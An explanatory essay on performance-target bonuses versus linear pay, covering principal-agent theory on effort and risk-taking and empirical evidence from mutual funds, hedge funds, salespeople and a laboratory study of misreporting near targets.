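An agent on a flat salary has no reason to pick the wrong option, but also no reason to work hard, and the principal usually can't see how hard the agent works. A target can motivate the agent to work hard at low cost to the principal, who may accept some bad choices in return.

### Why high thresholds make effort cheap

Suppose a manager can either work hard or coast. Hard work costs the manager the equivalent of 90,000 and changes the chances of each result:

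| Result (millions) | Chance if the manager coasts | Chance if the manager works | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 0.4 |
| 10 | 30% | 30% | 1 |
| 20 | 15% | 30% | 2 |
| 30 | 5% | 20% | 4 |

Work doubles the average result from 7.5 to 15 million. Both parties are risk-neutral, and the manager has limited liability, so performance pay can't fall below zero. The manager works if doing so adds at least 90,000 to expected pay. Each of these schemes just achieves that:

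| Pay scheme | Expected pay if the manager works | Expected pay if the manager coasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% of the result | 180,000 | 90,000 |
| 300,000 for reaching 10 million | 240,000 | 150,000 |
| 300,000 for reaching 20 million | 150,000 | 60,000 |
| 600,000 for reaching 30 million | 120,000 | 30,000 |

The principal has to pay 90,000 for the effort plus whatever the manager could have earned by coasting. A high threshold is cheap because a manager who coasts rarely reaches it. If the chance of the bonus is P₁ with effort and P₀ without, and effort costs c, the smallest bonus that works is c/(P₁ − P₀). Expected pay is then

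c × P₁/(P₁ − P₀)

which falls as the ratio P₁/P₀ rises. Diamond (1995), in *Managerial Incentives*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1998, uses the same formula to show that a principal who cares only about effort can put all the pay on the result with the highest ratio.

If pay never falls as the result rises, the scheme is equivalent to a set of bonuses, each paid for reaching a different threshold. The principal gets the most effort for the money by putting all of it on the threshold that induces the most effort per dollar, which leaves a simple bonus contract with one target.

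If results have no upper limit, a higher threshold may always be better for the principal. Barron and colleagues, citing Innes (1990), note that a principal would want to pay a risk-neutral agent only after arbitrarily high results, because those are the strongest evidence of effort. The bonus would then be enormous, and the agent would almost never earn it.

A cap on pay prevents this. *Midterm Review* (2026) proves that when pay must lie between zero and a cap, the principal loses nothing by paying the full cap above some bar and nothing below it. Starting from any other scheme, the principal can move pay from lower results to higher ones without changing the expected pay of an agent who works. An agent who shirks then expects less pay, because high results are relatively rare without work. The paper adds that the capped payment could equally be a fixed prize such as a promotion.

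Other limits on pay lead to different contracts. According to Palomino and Prat, Innes's main result is that the best contract under his restrictions resembles a debt, in which the principal takes everything up to a fixed amount and the agent keeps the rest. Poblete and Spulber (2011) find that either a debt or a capped bonus can be best, depending on where effort incentives bring the highest return.

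A bonus may also suit a firm that can't tell how able its workers are. *On the Optimality of One Size Fits all Contracts* (2012) shows that under limited liability it can be optimal to offer all workers a single bonus-type contract, even when they differ in ability.

The argument for high thresholds changes when the agent is risk-averse. The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*, on a study of performance targets, reports that a firm with sufficiently risk-averse managers should set the target below the performance it expects, as a form of insurance. This is another explanation for the easily reached targets that Merchant and Manzoni found in firms. Risk aversion may also be a reason to make pay smoother. *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard* (2025) finds that if the agent's utility is the logarithm of wealth, the best pay is often zero up to a threshold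 and then rises in a straight line, without a jump at the threshold.

### When the agent also controls one kind of risk

All these results leave out the agent's choice of risk. Palomino and Prat include it in their simpler model, but assume there that an idle manager can't gamble. In their general model, an idle manager can hold risky portfolios, for instance by buying assets at random, and may earn the bonus by luck.

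The formula for expected pay still holds, but P₁ and P₀ are now the chances of the bonus after the manager has chosen the level of risk that makes it most likely. The investor wants a threshold that leads to a high average return and low expected pay. These aims generally require different thresholds, so the best contract usually leads the manager to take too much or too little risk.

Palomino and Prat prove that a bonus contract is still among the best contracts if their method of solution, the first-order approach, is valid. This method checks only that the manager can't gain from a small change in risk. It can fail if a small change in pay makes the manager jump to a very different level of risk, as happens with the kinked portfolio that no single threshold could select.

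Two opposing forces determine whether the best threshold rises or falls. Raising it hurts an idle manager proportionally more than one who works, so the principal can pay less to motivate effort. But lowering it leads both to take less risk, which makes returns less noisy and shows more clearly who worked.

Which force wins depends on how much expected return the manager sacrifices by departing from the efficient risk. Suppose two divisions each have a highest mean of 110 million, at a standard deviation of 40 million. In the first, a standard deviation 20 million too high or too low reduces the mean by 10 million, and in the second by only 2 million. Effort costs the management team 4 million and raises the mean by 20 million at every level of risk. If results are normally distributed and the principal chooses the best bonus contract, the outcomes are:

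| | Changing risk costs much | Changing risk costs little |
|---|---|---|
| Best target (millions) | 114.5 | 106.5 |
| Standard deviation with effort (millions) | 42 | 30 |
| Mean with effort (millions) | 109.9 | 109.5 |
| Chance of the bonus with effort | 46% | 54% |
| Chance of the bonus without effort | 29% | 38% |
| Expected pay (millions) | 11.3 | 13.7 |

A target of 110 would lead to the efficient level of risk in both cases. The first principal sets a higher target and gets too much risk, while the second sets a lower one and gets too little.

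Palomino and Prat derive the dividing line for the case in which effort has a small effect and a small cost. Let s* be the efficient standard deviation, and let the mean fall by k(s − s*)²/2 when the agent chooses s instead. For normally distributed results, the agent takes too much risk if k is greater than √(π/2)/s*, or about 1.25/s*. This threshold is 0.031 for the two divisions, whose values of k are 0.05 and 0.01, so only the first is above it.

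Palomino and Prat acknowledge that their result may seem counterintuitive. It predicts that a fund manager who can trade any stock will get an easier target, and take less risk, than one who can trade only domestic stocks. But the model covers only one period, and they suspect that bonus contracts would be less attractive if the manager could respond to results during the year, because a manager who had fallen behind would gamble to catch up.

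Limited liability leads risk-neutral people to take riskier decisions when they act for themselves, but it may not have that effect on risk-neutral managers under contract. Malcomson (2010), in *Do Managers with Limited Liability Take More Risky Decisions?*, finds this for managers who must gather costly information before they decide.

### When the agent can design any gamble

Palomino and Prat's manager can change risk only by stretching or narrowing the distribution of returns. Barron and colleagues' agent, discussed in the last section, can add any fair gamble (a mean-preserving spread), so the best pay scheme makes the agent's utility concave in the result.

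Free gambling removes the cost advantage of a high threshold. Suppose that the manager in the first example can gamble after seeing the result, but can't end up below zero or above 30 million. With a threshold of 30 million, the chance of the bonus is the average result divided by 30, so it is 50% with effort and 25% without. The principal now needs a bonus of 360,000, which costs 180,000 on average. The table compares the cost of effort with and without gambling:

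| Pay scheme | Expected pay without gambling | Expected pay with free gambling |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the result | 180,000 | 180,000 |
| Bonus at 10 million | 240,000 | 240,000 |
| Bonus at 20 million | 150,000 | 195,000 |
| Bonus at 30 million | 120,000 | 180,000 |

Every bonus now costs at least as much as a simple share of the result. The bonus at 30 million costs the same as the share, but it leads the manager to gamble everything on the two extremes.

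Barron and colleagues find that, because of the same trade-off, straight-line pay is best when the agent is risk-neutral and has limited liability. Pay that rises ever more steeply would concentrate rewards on high results, but it encourages the agent to gamble. Pay that rises ever more slowly prevents gambling, but a straight line can give the agent a stronger reason to work by moving some of that pay from low results to high ones. If the principal is even slightly risk-averse, the straight line is the only optimal scheme.

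Linear pay can still be expensive, because it has to start at the worst result the agent can gamble on. If the manager could take gambles that risked a loss of 15 million, a 1.2% share would have to start at that loss. This would raise expected pay from 180,000 to 360,000 without changing the incentive to work. Barron and colleagues find that as the possible losses grow without limit, the principal accepts less and less effort.

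If the agent is risk-averse, the best pay scheme need not make the agent's utility linear in results everywhere. The principal may want utility to flatten at high results to protect the agent from risk, and the agent's ability to gamble does not prevent this.

### How many ways the agent can reshape risk

The two models disagree because one agent can reshape risk in a single way and the other in any way. The first example shows why this matters. Suppose the manager's only gamble is to exchange a sure 20 million for an even chance of 10 or 30 million. The manager has no reason to make or avoid this exchange as long as

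pay at 10 + pay at 30 = 2 × pay at 20

Paying the manager nothing at 10 million, 200,000 at 20 million and 400,000 at 30 million satisfies this condition. It gives the manager just enough reason to work and costs 140,000 on average, compared with 180,000 for a straight share.

Suppose the manager can also exchange a sure 10 million for an even chance of 0 or 20 million. The cheaper scheme pays nothing for the sure 10 million but 100,000 on average for the gamble, so the manager gambles. Pay must rise in a straight line, by the same amount at each step, to remove the reason for both exchanges.

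Diamond turns this into a general argument about effort and choices. If the agent can vary the chances of the different results in as many ways as the principal can vary pay, the best scheme approaches a straight line as the cost of effort becomes small relative to the results. Departing from the line can save on pay, but it distorts choices. The loss from the distortion grows with the size of the results, while the saving depends on the cost of effort. If the agent has fewer ways to vary the chances, several schemes lead to the right choices, and the principal can use the one that induces effort for the least pay.

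Diamond has in mind large firms with profits in the billions, where expected pay in the millions is enough to induce effort. Even in the small example, a straight share costs only 60,000 more than the cheapest bonus without gambling, or 0.4% of the average result, and a single distorted choice could easily cost more than that.

The argument also applies to pay that compares a firm with its industry. Such pay can lower the cost of motivating managers by filtering out luck, but managers will give up expected return to follow the industry more closely if they can. Diamond finds that the best scheme then tends to leave out the comparison as the cost of effort becomes relatively small.

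Intermediate schemes can be best when gambling is costly to the agent. In an extension by Barron and colleagues, this personal cost rises with the spread of the gamble, and the best pay curves upwards just enough that the agent gains nothing by gambling. Suppose each unit of variance, measured in millions squared, costs the manager in the example 200. The principal can then pay 6,800 per million plus 200 times the square of the result in millions. A coin toss between 5 and 15 million raises expected pay by 5,000 compared with a sure 10 million, but also costs the manager 5,000. This scheme induces effort for 168,000, which is 12,000 less than the straight share. As the cost of gambling falls, the best scheme approaches a straight line.

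### Moving results through time

An agent who can't gamble may still be able to move results from one period to another. Barron and colleagues show that if the pay scheme is the same in every period, the share of time spent at each level of output plays the same role as the probability of that output. Suppose a salesperson can sell 60 units a year and earns a bonus for every month with sales of 10. Selling 5 every month earns no bonus, while selling 10 a month for six months earns six. A fixed commission per sale removes the reason to shift sales in this way.

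Jensen describes a scheme of this kind that Chrysler introduced for its dealers in January 2001. Dealers earned $150 per vehicle if they sold just over 75% of their monthly target, $250 if they reached the target and $500 if they exceeded it by more than 10%. With a target of 100, a dealer who sold 100 vehicles in each of two months would earn $50,000, while one who sold 80 in the first month and 120 in the second would earn $72,000. In April, Chrysler's sales fell by 18%, compared with about 10% for the industry. Jensen believes that dealers who saw they would miss the higher bonuses delayed sales until May. Chrysler attributed the fall to dealers finding the programme hard to understand.

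Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom derived linear pay in 1987 from a model in which the agent works over a period and sees the results build up. With a target bonus at the end, an agent who is far ahead or hopelessly behind has little incentive to keep working, whereas a fixed share of the results gives the same incentive every day. Their proof assumes an exponential utility function and no limited liability. *A continuous-time dynamic contracting problem with limited liability and finite horizon* (2026) adds limited liability, which sets a lower limit on pay. In that model's best contract, the agent receives a signing bonus and may stop working before the contract ends.

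A principal may also want different amounts of risk at different times. In *Optimal Project Management* (2026), the agent controls both effort and risk, and the principal sees neither. The best contract encourages risk while little is at stake, then penalises breakdowns to discourage it once the project has made enough progress.

### When the principal doesn't know what the agent can do

*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) summarises another argument for linear pay, which Gabriel Carroll gave in 2015. In his model, the principal knows only some of the agent's possible actions and judges each contract by the worst outcome it could lead to. If both parties are risk-neutral and the agent has limited liability, some linear contract is optimal.

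A linear contract offers a guarantee because it ties the two parties' gains together. Suppose the agent gets a share α of the result and could earn U, after the cost of effort, from an action the principal knows about. The agent will choose an unknown action only if it offers at least U, so the expected result must be at least U/α. The principal then gets at least

(1 − α)/α × U

In the first example, a share of about 7.7% gives the principal the best guarantee, an expected 12.8 million whatever else the manager might be able to do. A bonus of 600,000 for reaching 30 million guarantees only about 1.5 million, because the manager might have an effortless project that brings in 30 million slightly more than 5% of the time and nothing otherwise, and would prefer it to hard work.

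This protection can substantially reduce the payoff of a principal who does know the agent's possible actions. The survey reports that, in the worst case, the gap between linear contracts and the best contract grows in proportion to the number of actions.

### Jensen's case for straight-line bonuses

Jensen's proposal to take targets out of pay rests on the same reasoning. In the typical plan he describes, a manager gets no bonus below about 80% of the budget, a substantial bonus on reaching that threshold, and more as results improve, up to a cap at about 120%. Managers just below the threshold bring revenue forward and postpone expenses. Managers who can't reach it do the opposite, since a worse result doesn't reduce this year's bonus and makes next year's easier to earn. Those near the cap also hold results back.

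Some of this only moves profit from one year to another, but some of it wastes money. One manufacturer shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands and completed them in a warehouse near the customer, so it could record the sales in time for its managers' bonuses.

A straight line removes the thresholds that reward such behaviour, but the firm still has to choose a performance measure and decide where the line starts and how steeply it rises. Raising the starting point after every good year would bring back the ratchet effect. Jensen suggests fixing the lines several years ahead, though he admits this is hard. He also acknowledges that dishonest managers may still overstate their results, since higher results always mean higher pay.

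### Targets as goals

Principals also set targets because goals can motivate people even without a reward. The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham are the best-known advocates of this view. Jensen quotes Locke's summary of more than 500 studies, about 90% of which found positive effects. In one survey of real organisations, goals improved performance by 16% on average.

Targets can also be too hard. Rablen (2010), in *Performance Targets, Effort and Risk-Taking*, cites studies in which people with specific targets outperformed people told to do their best, and others in which effort fell once the target became too hard. Rablen explains both patterns with the S-shaped utility function of prospect theory, treating the target as the point that divides gains from losses.

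For example, suppose exceeding the target by x brings satisfaction of √x, while falling short by x brings a loss of 2√x. An extra unit of output is then worth 2 to someone who is one unit short, but only 0.34 to someone who is nine units short. Raising an easy target therefore strengthens the motivation to work, but raising the target too far weakens that motivation.

The same feelings affect how people choose between risks, even without a bonus. Someone who expects to fall 4 short feels a loss of 4, but a coin toss between falling 8 short and just reaching the target brings an average felt loss of about 2.8, so they prefer the toss. Someone who expects to exceed the target by 4 would reject a similar toss. In Rablen's model, an agent whose target is above expected output will accept some risk without compensation, and raising the target further leads to less effort and more risk. The principal's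 best target is still above expected output, because the fear of falling short makes the agent work harder.

Locke proposes keeping goals for motivation but paying for performance, which would combine a target with a straight-line bonus. Jensen doubts this would end the gaming. He cites an experiment in which people who narrowly missed a goal were more likely to lie about their results than people told only to do their best, even when no money depended on the goal.

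Demanding goals are worthwhile only if the performance they add over linear pay, before any gaming, is greater than the cost of the gaming. Jensen argues that most studies of goals measure this gain but miss most of the cost of gaming, because laboratory tasks are too short and the stakes too small for people to discover all the ways to cheat. He guesses that the costs usually exceed the benefits, but concedes that good statistical evidence is lacking.

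## Do people who are paid by target behave this way?

Most of the evidence on risk comes from fund managers, because researchers can estimate how much risk a fund takes from how much its returns vary. An agent who is paid a fixed bonus for reaching a target is predicted to take more risk when the target is out of reach and less when it is nearly secured. But many fund managers earn more for every point by which they beat a target, so the prediction for them is different.

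Suppose a manager has to match a benchmark, such as a share index, over the calendar year. At mid-year the manager considers doubling the fund's risk, so that the standard deviation of its second-half return relative to the benchmark rises from 5 to 10 percentage points. If that relative return is normally distributed with a mean of zero, the extra risk has these effects:

| Position at mid-year | Change in the chance of matching the benchmark | Change in the average excess over the benchmark (counting a shortfall as zero) |
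|---|---|---|
| 10 points behind | +14 points | +0.8 points |
| 5 points behind | +15 points | +1.6 points |
| Level | 0 | +2.0 points |
| 5 points ahead | −15 points | +1.6 points |
| 10 points ahead | −14 points | +0.8 points |

A manager paid a fixed bonus for beating a benchmark should take more risk when behind and less when ahead. If the bonus instead grows with the margin over the benchmark, the manager gains from extra risk in every position, and gains most when level with the benchmark. A manager who adds risk while ahead is therefore evidence against the theory only if the contract is close to a fixed bonus.

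### Mutual fund managers at mid-year

Mutual fund managers often have something close to a plain bonus. In *Compensation Structures in the Mutual Fund Industry*, published in strategy+business, finance professors Keith Brown and Laura Starks describe a typical scheme that ranks managers against their peers at the end of the year. A manager in the top quarter gets a bonus of 100% of base salary, one in the next quarter gets 50%, and one below the median gets no bonus.

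Brown, Harlow and Starks tested the prediction in *Of Tournaments and Temptations* (1996), using data on 334 growth-oriented funds from 1976 to 1991. They sorted each year's funds into mid-year winners and losers, and compared the volatility of each fund's returns before and after mid-year. The losers tended to increase volatility more than the winners did. According to strategy+business, the pattern was much stronger in the last few years of the sample.

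In *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives* (1995 working paper, published in a journal in 1997), Chevalier and Ellison measured risk more directly, using the shares that funds held in September and December of the same year. These holdings depend less on market swings than volatility does. The sample covered growth funds and growth and income funds from 1982 to 1992. They first estimated how much new money a fund attracts at each level of return, then worked out when extra risk would bring in more money on average. Funds changed the riskiness of their holdings as expected from these incentives. However, the reward here is future business for the fund company, which doesn't depend on reaching a single target.

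Later studies often failed to find the same behaviour. Lee, Trzcinka and Venkatesan, in *Mutual Fund Risk-Shifting and Management Contracts*, list four papers with contrary evidence. One of them, Busse (2001), found that the effect disappears when daily returns replace monthly ones. *Changes in Mutual Fund Flows and Managerial Incentives* reports that before 2000, but not after, poor performers took more risk towards the end of the year.

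Even where winners and losers differ, the difference doesn't show which group changed its behaviour. Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024), in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, argue that the leaders did. In their model, several managers compete for one prize. Those who are behind already take as much risk as they can, and the leader plays safe only if the lead is large.

For example, suppose a leader has two rivals tied for second, and the return of each rival over the rest of the year has a standard deviation of 10 points. With a lead of 2 points, the leader wins 34% of the time by taking no risk and 39% by taking as much as the rivals, because at least one rival will probably do well enough to overtake a leader who takes no risk. With a lead of 10 points, the chances are 71% without risk and 63% with it.

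Chen and colleagues tested the model on daily returns from 1999 to 2022, with 58,419 yearly records of funds in twelve investment styles. They compared each fund's volatility in the second half of the year with its volatility in the first. Funds in the top fifth of their style at the end of June cut their annualised volatility by 0.42 percentage points more than funds in the middle, a small difference given that average volatility was 20%.

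Leaders with larger leads cut risk more, as the model predicts. Each further point of lead over the boundary of the top fifth went with a further cut of 0.63 points. Most leads were small. The median leader was 1.5 points above the boundary and only one in twenty was more than 3.4 points above it, a difference that corresponds to a cut of about 1.1 points. Leaders also cut risk more towards the end of the year, when rivals have less time to catch up, and the cut in December was 0.82 points.

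The funds in the bottom fifth don't fit the theory. They cut volatility by 0.34 points more than the middle funds did, and the further behind they were, the more they cut it. Chen and colleagues suggest that managers who are far behind may fear losing their jobs.

Cuts in risk at both ends of the ranking may also have a more mundane explanation. A fund that happens to take a lot of risk in the first half of the year is likely to finish June near the top or bottom. If its risk then returns to normal, it will seem to have cut risk because of its rank. Chen and colleagues address this bias by noting that distance from the middle matters more for leaders than for trailing funds, which suggests that the leaders' cuts are at least partly deliberate. This is a reasonable argument about the difference between the two groups, but it doesn't show how much of the cut in either group is a response to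 incentives.

Lee and colleagues instead looked up how each manager was paid. They cite a 2016 study by Ma, Tang and Gómez, which found that more than 79% of managers have pay that depends on performance against a benchmark, with no penalty for falling short. Lee and colleagues assume that such a bonus rises with the excess over the benchmark, as in the last column of the table above, so they expect managers who are close to the benchmark at mid-year to take the most extra risk.

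A study of 3,265 US equity funds from 2000 to 2013 found this behaviour. The effect was strongest among managers with a clearly defined benchmark and absent among those without performance pay. When the study assigned each fund a benchmark at random, distance from it no longer mattered. The study estimated the cost to investors at about $26 billion a year.

The exception was managers with extremely poor returns, who also added risk. Lee and colleagues attribute this to fear of dismissal, but Chen and colleagues use the same fear to explain trailing managers who cut risk. An explanation that fits both results is weak until someone shows when the fear leads managers to add risk and when it leads them to cut it.

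### Hedge fund managers below the fee threshold

Most hedge funds have an explicit threshold in their contracts. The manager earns a management fee, which is a yearly percentage of the assets, and a performance fee, which is typically 20% of gains above the high-water mark. This mark is the highest value at which the fund has already paid a performance fee, so a manager who loses money must recover the loss before earning the fee again.

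de Figueiredo, Rawley and Shelef (2013), in *Bad Bets*, studied 3,845 hedge funds from 1994 to 2006. A simple comparison of funds above and below the mark would be misleading, because a manager who likes risk is more likely to end up far below it. They therefore used only the part of each fund's distance from the mark that they could predict from market movements affecting all funds with the same strategy. When emerging markets crashed in 1998, for example, funds that invested there fell below their marks whatever their managers' taste for risk.

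The average fund below its high-water mark needed a gain of about 16% to get back. Falling that far raised the variance of its monthly returns by about 50%. The increase was 28% after allowing for changes in the riskiness of the strategy as a whole, which for a fund with average variance means the standard deviation of monthly returns rose from about 6.3% to 7.2%. Yearly returns fell by 2.3 percentage points. Shelef (2013), in *Essays on Contracting*, a doctoral thesis that includes a version of this work, reports almost the same figures, with a 50% increase in risk and a 2.1-point drop in performance. Ray (2015), in *The Downside of High Water Marks*, also finds that below the mark, volatility rises and the expected return per unit of risk falls.

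So far this agrees with the prediction, but risk doesn't keep rising as the threshold gets further away. The estimates of de Figueiredo and colleagues imply that a manager who needs a gain of 50% adds about twice the average fund's variance, while one who needs 100% adds about as much as the average fund has. The increase at 100% is not significantly different from zero. Only about 2% of funds ever needed a gain of 75% or more.

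The retreat from risk makes sense given how these managers earn their fees. An agent paid only a bonus for reaching a target has nothing to lose when far below it, but a hedge fund manager still collects a percentage of the assets. Beyond some point, extra risk lowers the expected return, and with it the expected income from that percentage. When the threshold is very distant, the small chance of reaching it no longer makes up for that loss.

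A much larger set of official records shows a weaker effect. Andrews and Gadgil (2024), in *The Who and How of Hedge Fund Risk Shifting*, used 10,274 yearly records from 2013 to 2022, taken from confidential filings that large US hedge funds must make to regulators. Earlier studies relied on voluntary reports to databases, and funds sometimes withhold or smooth poor returns. Funds below their high-water mark in June increased the standard deviation of their monthly returns by 0.1 percentage points more than other funds did, according to the main results, or by 0.2 according to the paper's introduction. Both figures are small compared with an average of 4%, and well below the rise of about 0.8 points in the earlier study.

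Andrews and Gadgil also compared funds with one another and found that those in the bottom fifth at mid-year added the most risk, but those in the top fifth added risk too. A fixed bonus for reaching a target would have made the leaders more cautious. Hedge fund fees, however, keep rising with profits, and strong returns attract new investors, so leading managers have no fixed bonus to protect. Brown, Goetzmann and Park (2001) had found that leading hedge funds cut risk and poor performers hardly changed it. Andrews and Gadgil suggest that the difference may come from the data, the kinds of funds included or changes in the industry.

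### Where gambling is weak

Several features of hedge funds seem to restrain gambling. One is the manager's interest in staying in business to earn future management fees, an incentive that a plain one-year bonus does not provide. Yin and Zhang find in *Risking or Derisking* that these future fees are the largest part of a hedge fund manager's total pay, and that managers take less risk when the fees matter more.

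*Tournament behavior in hedge funds* reports that managers add less risk after poor performance if the fund is in little danger of closing, they have a lot of their own money in it, or their performance fee depends on a high-water mark. The mark tempts managers to gamble to reach it, but a failed gamble leaves them further below it the following year. If the threshold were reset each January, the loss would no longer count against them.

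The evidence on how investing their own money affects managers' risk-taking is not clear-cut. Andrews and Gadgil also find that the link between poor performance and extra risk is weaker when managers have invested in their funds. But when they separated the best and worst performers, they found that the link was weaker because leading managers with a stake added more risk, rather than because trailing managers added less.

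Lenders and investors also affect what managers do. In the same study, when funds fell below the mark, those that borrow raised their volatility less than those that don't, perhaps because lenders watch them or limit their credit. Poor performers added more risk if their investors could withdraw money within a month. The threat of withdrawals seems to give managers a further reason to gamble, although investors might regard easy withdrawal as protection against a bad manager.

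### Is it the bonus, the goal or the effort?

A person who sees a target as the line between gains and losses may gamble to avoid falling short, even without a bonus. In 2009, George Wu, Richard Larrick and Chip Heath wrote about "goal-induced risk taking" in negotiation and decisions. Wu has also co-written studies that treat marathon runners' goals as reference points. A fund manager below a threshold has both a financial and a psychological reason to add risk, and we can't tell from the fund's volatility alone which one is driving the manager.

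Differences between contracts help to separate the two explanations. If missing the mark were painful in itself, the size of the performance fee shouldn't matter much. de Figueiredo and colleagues compared funds by the ratio of the performance fee to the management fee. A fund with an average ratio increased its variance by 36% when it fell below the mark, while one with a much lower ratio increased it by only 4%. For a fund with no performance fee, the estimated effect was not significantly different from zero. Lee and colleagues' comparison of mutual fund managers with and without performance pay also suggests that performance pay matters.

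But neither study assigned contracts at random, so managers who like risk may have sought out jobs with high performance fees. Lee and colleagues matched funds on observable characteristics, but the funds may still have differed in other ways. The fee comparison among hedge funds also relies on limited variation, because 80% of the funds had the same performance fee. The two results make it likely that money matters, but they don't show that goals have no effect of their own.

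Effort is harder to separate from risk, because nobody observes it. A hedge fund's returns might fall below the mark because the manager makes bad bets or because the manager has stopped trying. de Figueiredo and colleagues estimate the shares of these causes by comparing managers at different distances:

| Managers | Fall in yearly return for each 1% of distance below the mark |
|---|---|
| Those who need a gain of less than 75% | 0.37 points |
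| Those who need more | 0.07 points |

They assume that managers in the second group have stopped adding risk, so their loss of 0.07 points is due entirely to reduced effort. If effort falls at the same rate in the first group, the remaining 0.30 points of that group's loss must come from added risk. On this reasoning, risk accounts for 82% of the first group's loss and reduced effort for 18%.

The second assumption is weaker. Managers may lose most of their motivation soon after falling below the threshold. Effort would then fall faster near the threshold than far from it, and would account for more than 18% of the loss there. If managers far below the threshold are still adding some risk, effort would account for less than 18%. The finding that returns fall as risk rises is more reliable than the exact split.

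Workplace evidence raises a different difficulty because employees sometimes choose their own targets. *Partition at Your Own Risk* (2023) examines 20,133 employees at 18 large firms in an all-or-nothing programme with $9.4 million in rewards. Nearly half chose lower goals than the study's benchmark model predicted. This caution is compatible with the theory. Once a target is fixed, the agent's attitude to risk doesn't affect its choices. But if harder goals carry larger rewards, choosing a goal means weighing the size of the reward against the chance of getting it, so firms that let employees set their own targets should expect attitudes to risk to matter.

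### Moving sales across deadlines

Agents can also reach a target without gambling, by changing when results count. Jensen's car dealers are one example. Barron and colleagues cite studies by Oyer (1998) and Larkin (2014) as evidence that salespeople hurry or delay sales to meet their quotas, and research on executives who cut maintenance to reach earnings targets.

de Figueiredo and colleagues distinguish the pay schemes in this research. Oyer studied quotas, while Larkin studied commissions whose rate rises as sales increase, which salespeople appear to exploit deliberately and at considerable cost to their employers.

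Such a cost can arise when a salesperson changes the timing of deals to earn more commission. Suppose a salesperson earns 2% on the first $500,000 of sales in a quarter and 10% on anything above that. Two customers are each ready to sign a $500,000 deal, one now and one next quarter. If each signs when ready, the salesperson earns $10,000 per quarter, or $20,000 in all. If both sign in the same quarter, the salesperson earns $60,000. Even if the second customer demands a 10% discount to sign early, the salesperson earns $55,000. The firm then loses $50,000 in revenue and pays $35,000 more in commission for the same two deals.

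This behaviour supports the general claim that people respond to thresholds, but it provides little evidence about how much risk they choose to take. It also makes results near a target hard to interpret. If executives' profits cluster just above the figure that earns a bonus, the executives may have worked harder, brought sales forward, postponed repairs or misreported. They could have done any of these without choosing a safer or riskier project.

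### Misreporting near the target

In a laboratory, experimenters can tell false reports from real results because they can check both. In *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?*, Cadsby, Song and Tapon recruited 158 students at a Canadian university to make words from sets of letters in seven one-minute rounds. The students reported their own scores and collected their pay on that basis. They did not know that a unique set of letters in a final trial round let the researchers match each report to its workbook without learning the student's name.

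One group earned 40 cents per word. A second earned $3.60 for each round with at least nine words, the same as nine words would earn in the first group. A third earned $3.60 for each round in which they ranked at or above the 85th percentile of their session. All three groups made about the same number of correct words, so the target neither raised nor lowered output compared with the other schemes. Reporting was very different:

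| | Pay per word | Target | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct words per person | 41.6 | 43.8 | 42.4 |
| Words over-claimed per person | 1.5 | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| Rounds with an over-claim, per person | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| People who over-claimed at least once | 33% | 54% | 32% |

Some over-claims may have been honest mistakes. Another student had marked each workbook, so Cadsby and colleagues could also count only the cases in which someone overruled a correct mark in their own favour. By this measure, 46% of those with a target cheated at least once, compared with 25% of those who earned a fixed sum per word and 26% of those in the tournament.

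People in the target group earned nothing from about a quarter of the words they actively over-claimed, for example because they claimed eight words when they needed nine. Excluding these words, and counting only rounds in which cheating could earn them money, people over-claimed an average of 0.50 words per round under the target and 0.18 when paid per word. This difference is borderline statistically significant.

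The researchers explain cheating as students weighing the extra pay against the guilt of lying. With a target, a student with eight words could gain $3.60 by claiming one more, but with pay per word the same lie would earn only 40 cents. If bigger lies cause more guilt, cheating should be most common just below the target, and it was. Each word closer to the target multiplied the odds of cheating by about 4.4.

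Low pay could explain part of the extra cheating. Nine words was the 85th percentile in a trial run, so an honest student could expect to earn the bonus in only about 15% of rounds, which averages roughly 54 cents a round. Students paid per word earned $2.40 for a typical round of six words. But the tournament offered the same bonus to a similarly small share of students, and students in it cheated no more than those paid per word.

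The tournament differed from the target in two other ways. Students couldn't know how large a lie they needed, and anyone who cheated took the bonus from a fellow student instead of from the researchers' budget. We can't tell from the experiment which of these differences mattered. Each scheme also had only one session, so anything unusual about a session would look like an effect of the pay scheme.

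The results support Jensen's claim that targets encourage lying more than linear pay does, though linear pay doesn't prevent it, as he acknowledged. The participant who over-claimed the most in the experiment was paid a fixed sum per word and claimed 38 extra words, almost half of the total over-claimed by that group. People paid by target have little reason to claim much more than the target.

Cadsby and colleagues suggest that a firm should check reports differently under linear pay and under a target. Checking unusually high claims would catch large lies under linear pay. Under a target, false reports are mostly close to the true result, so random checks of people who claim to have reached the target would probably work better. The experiment had no checks or penalties, so how much either would reduce cheating is still unknown.
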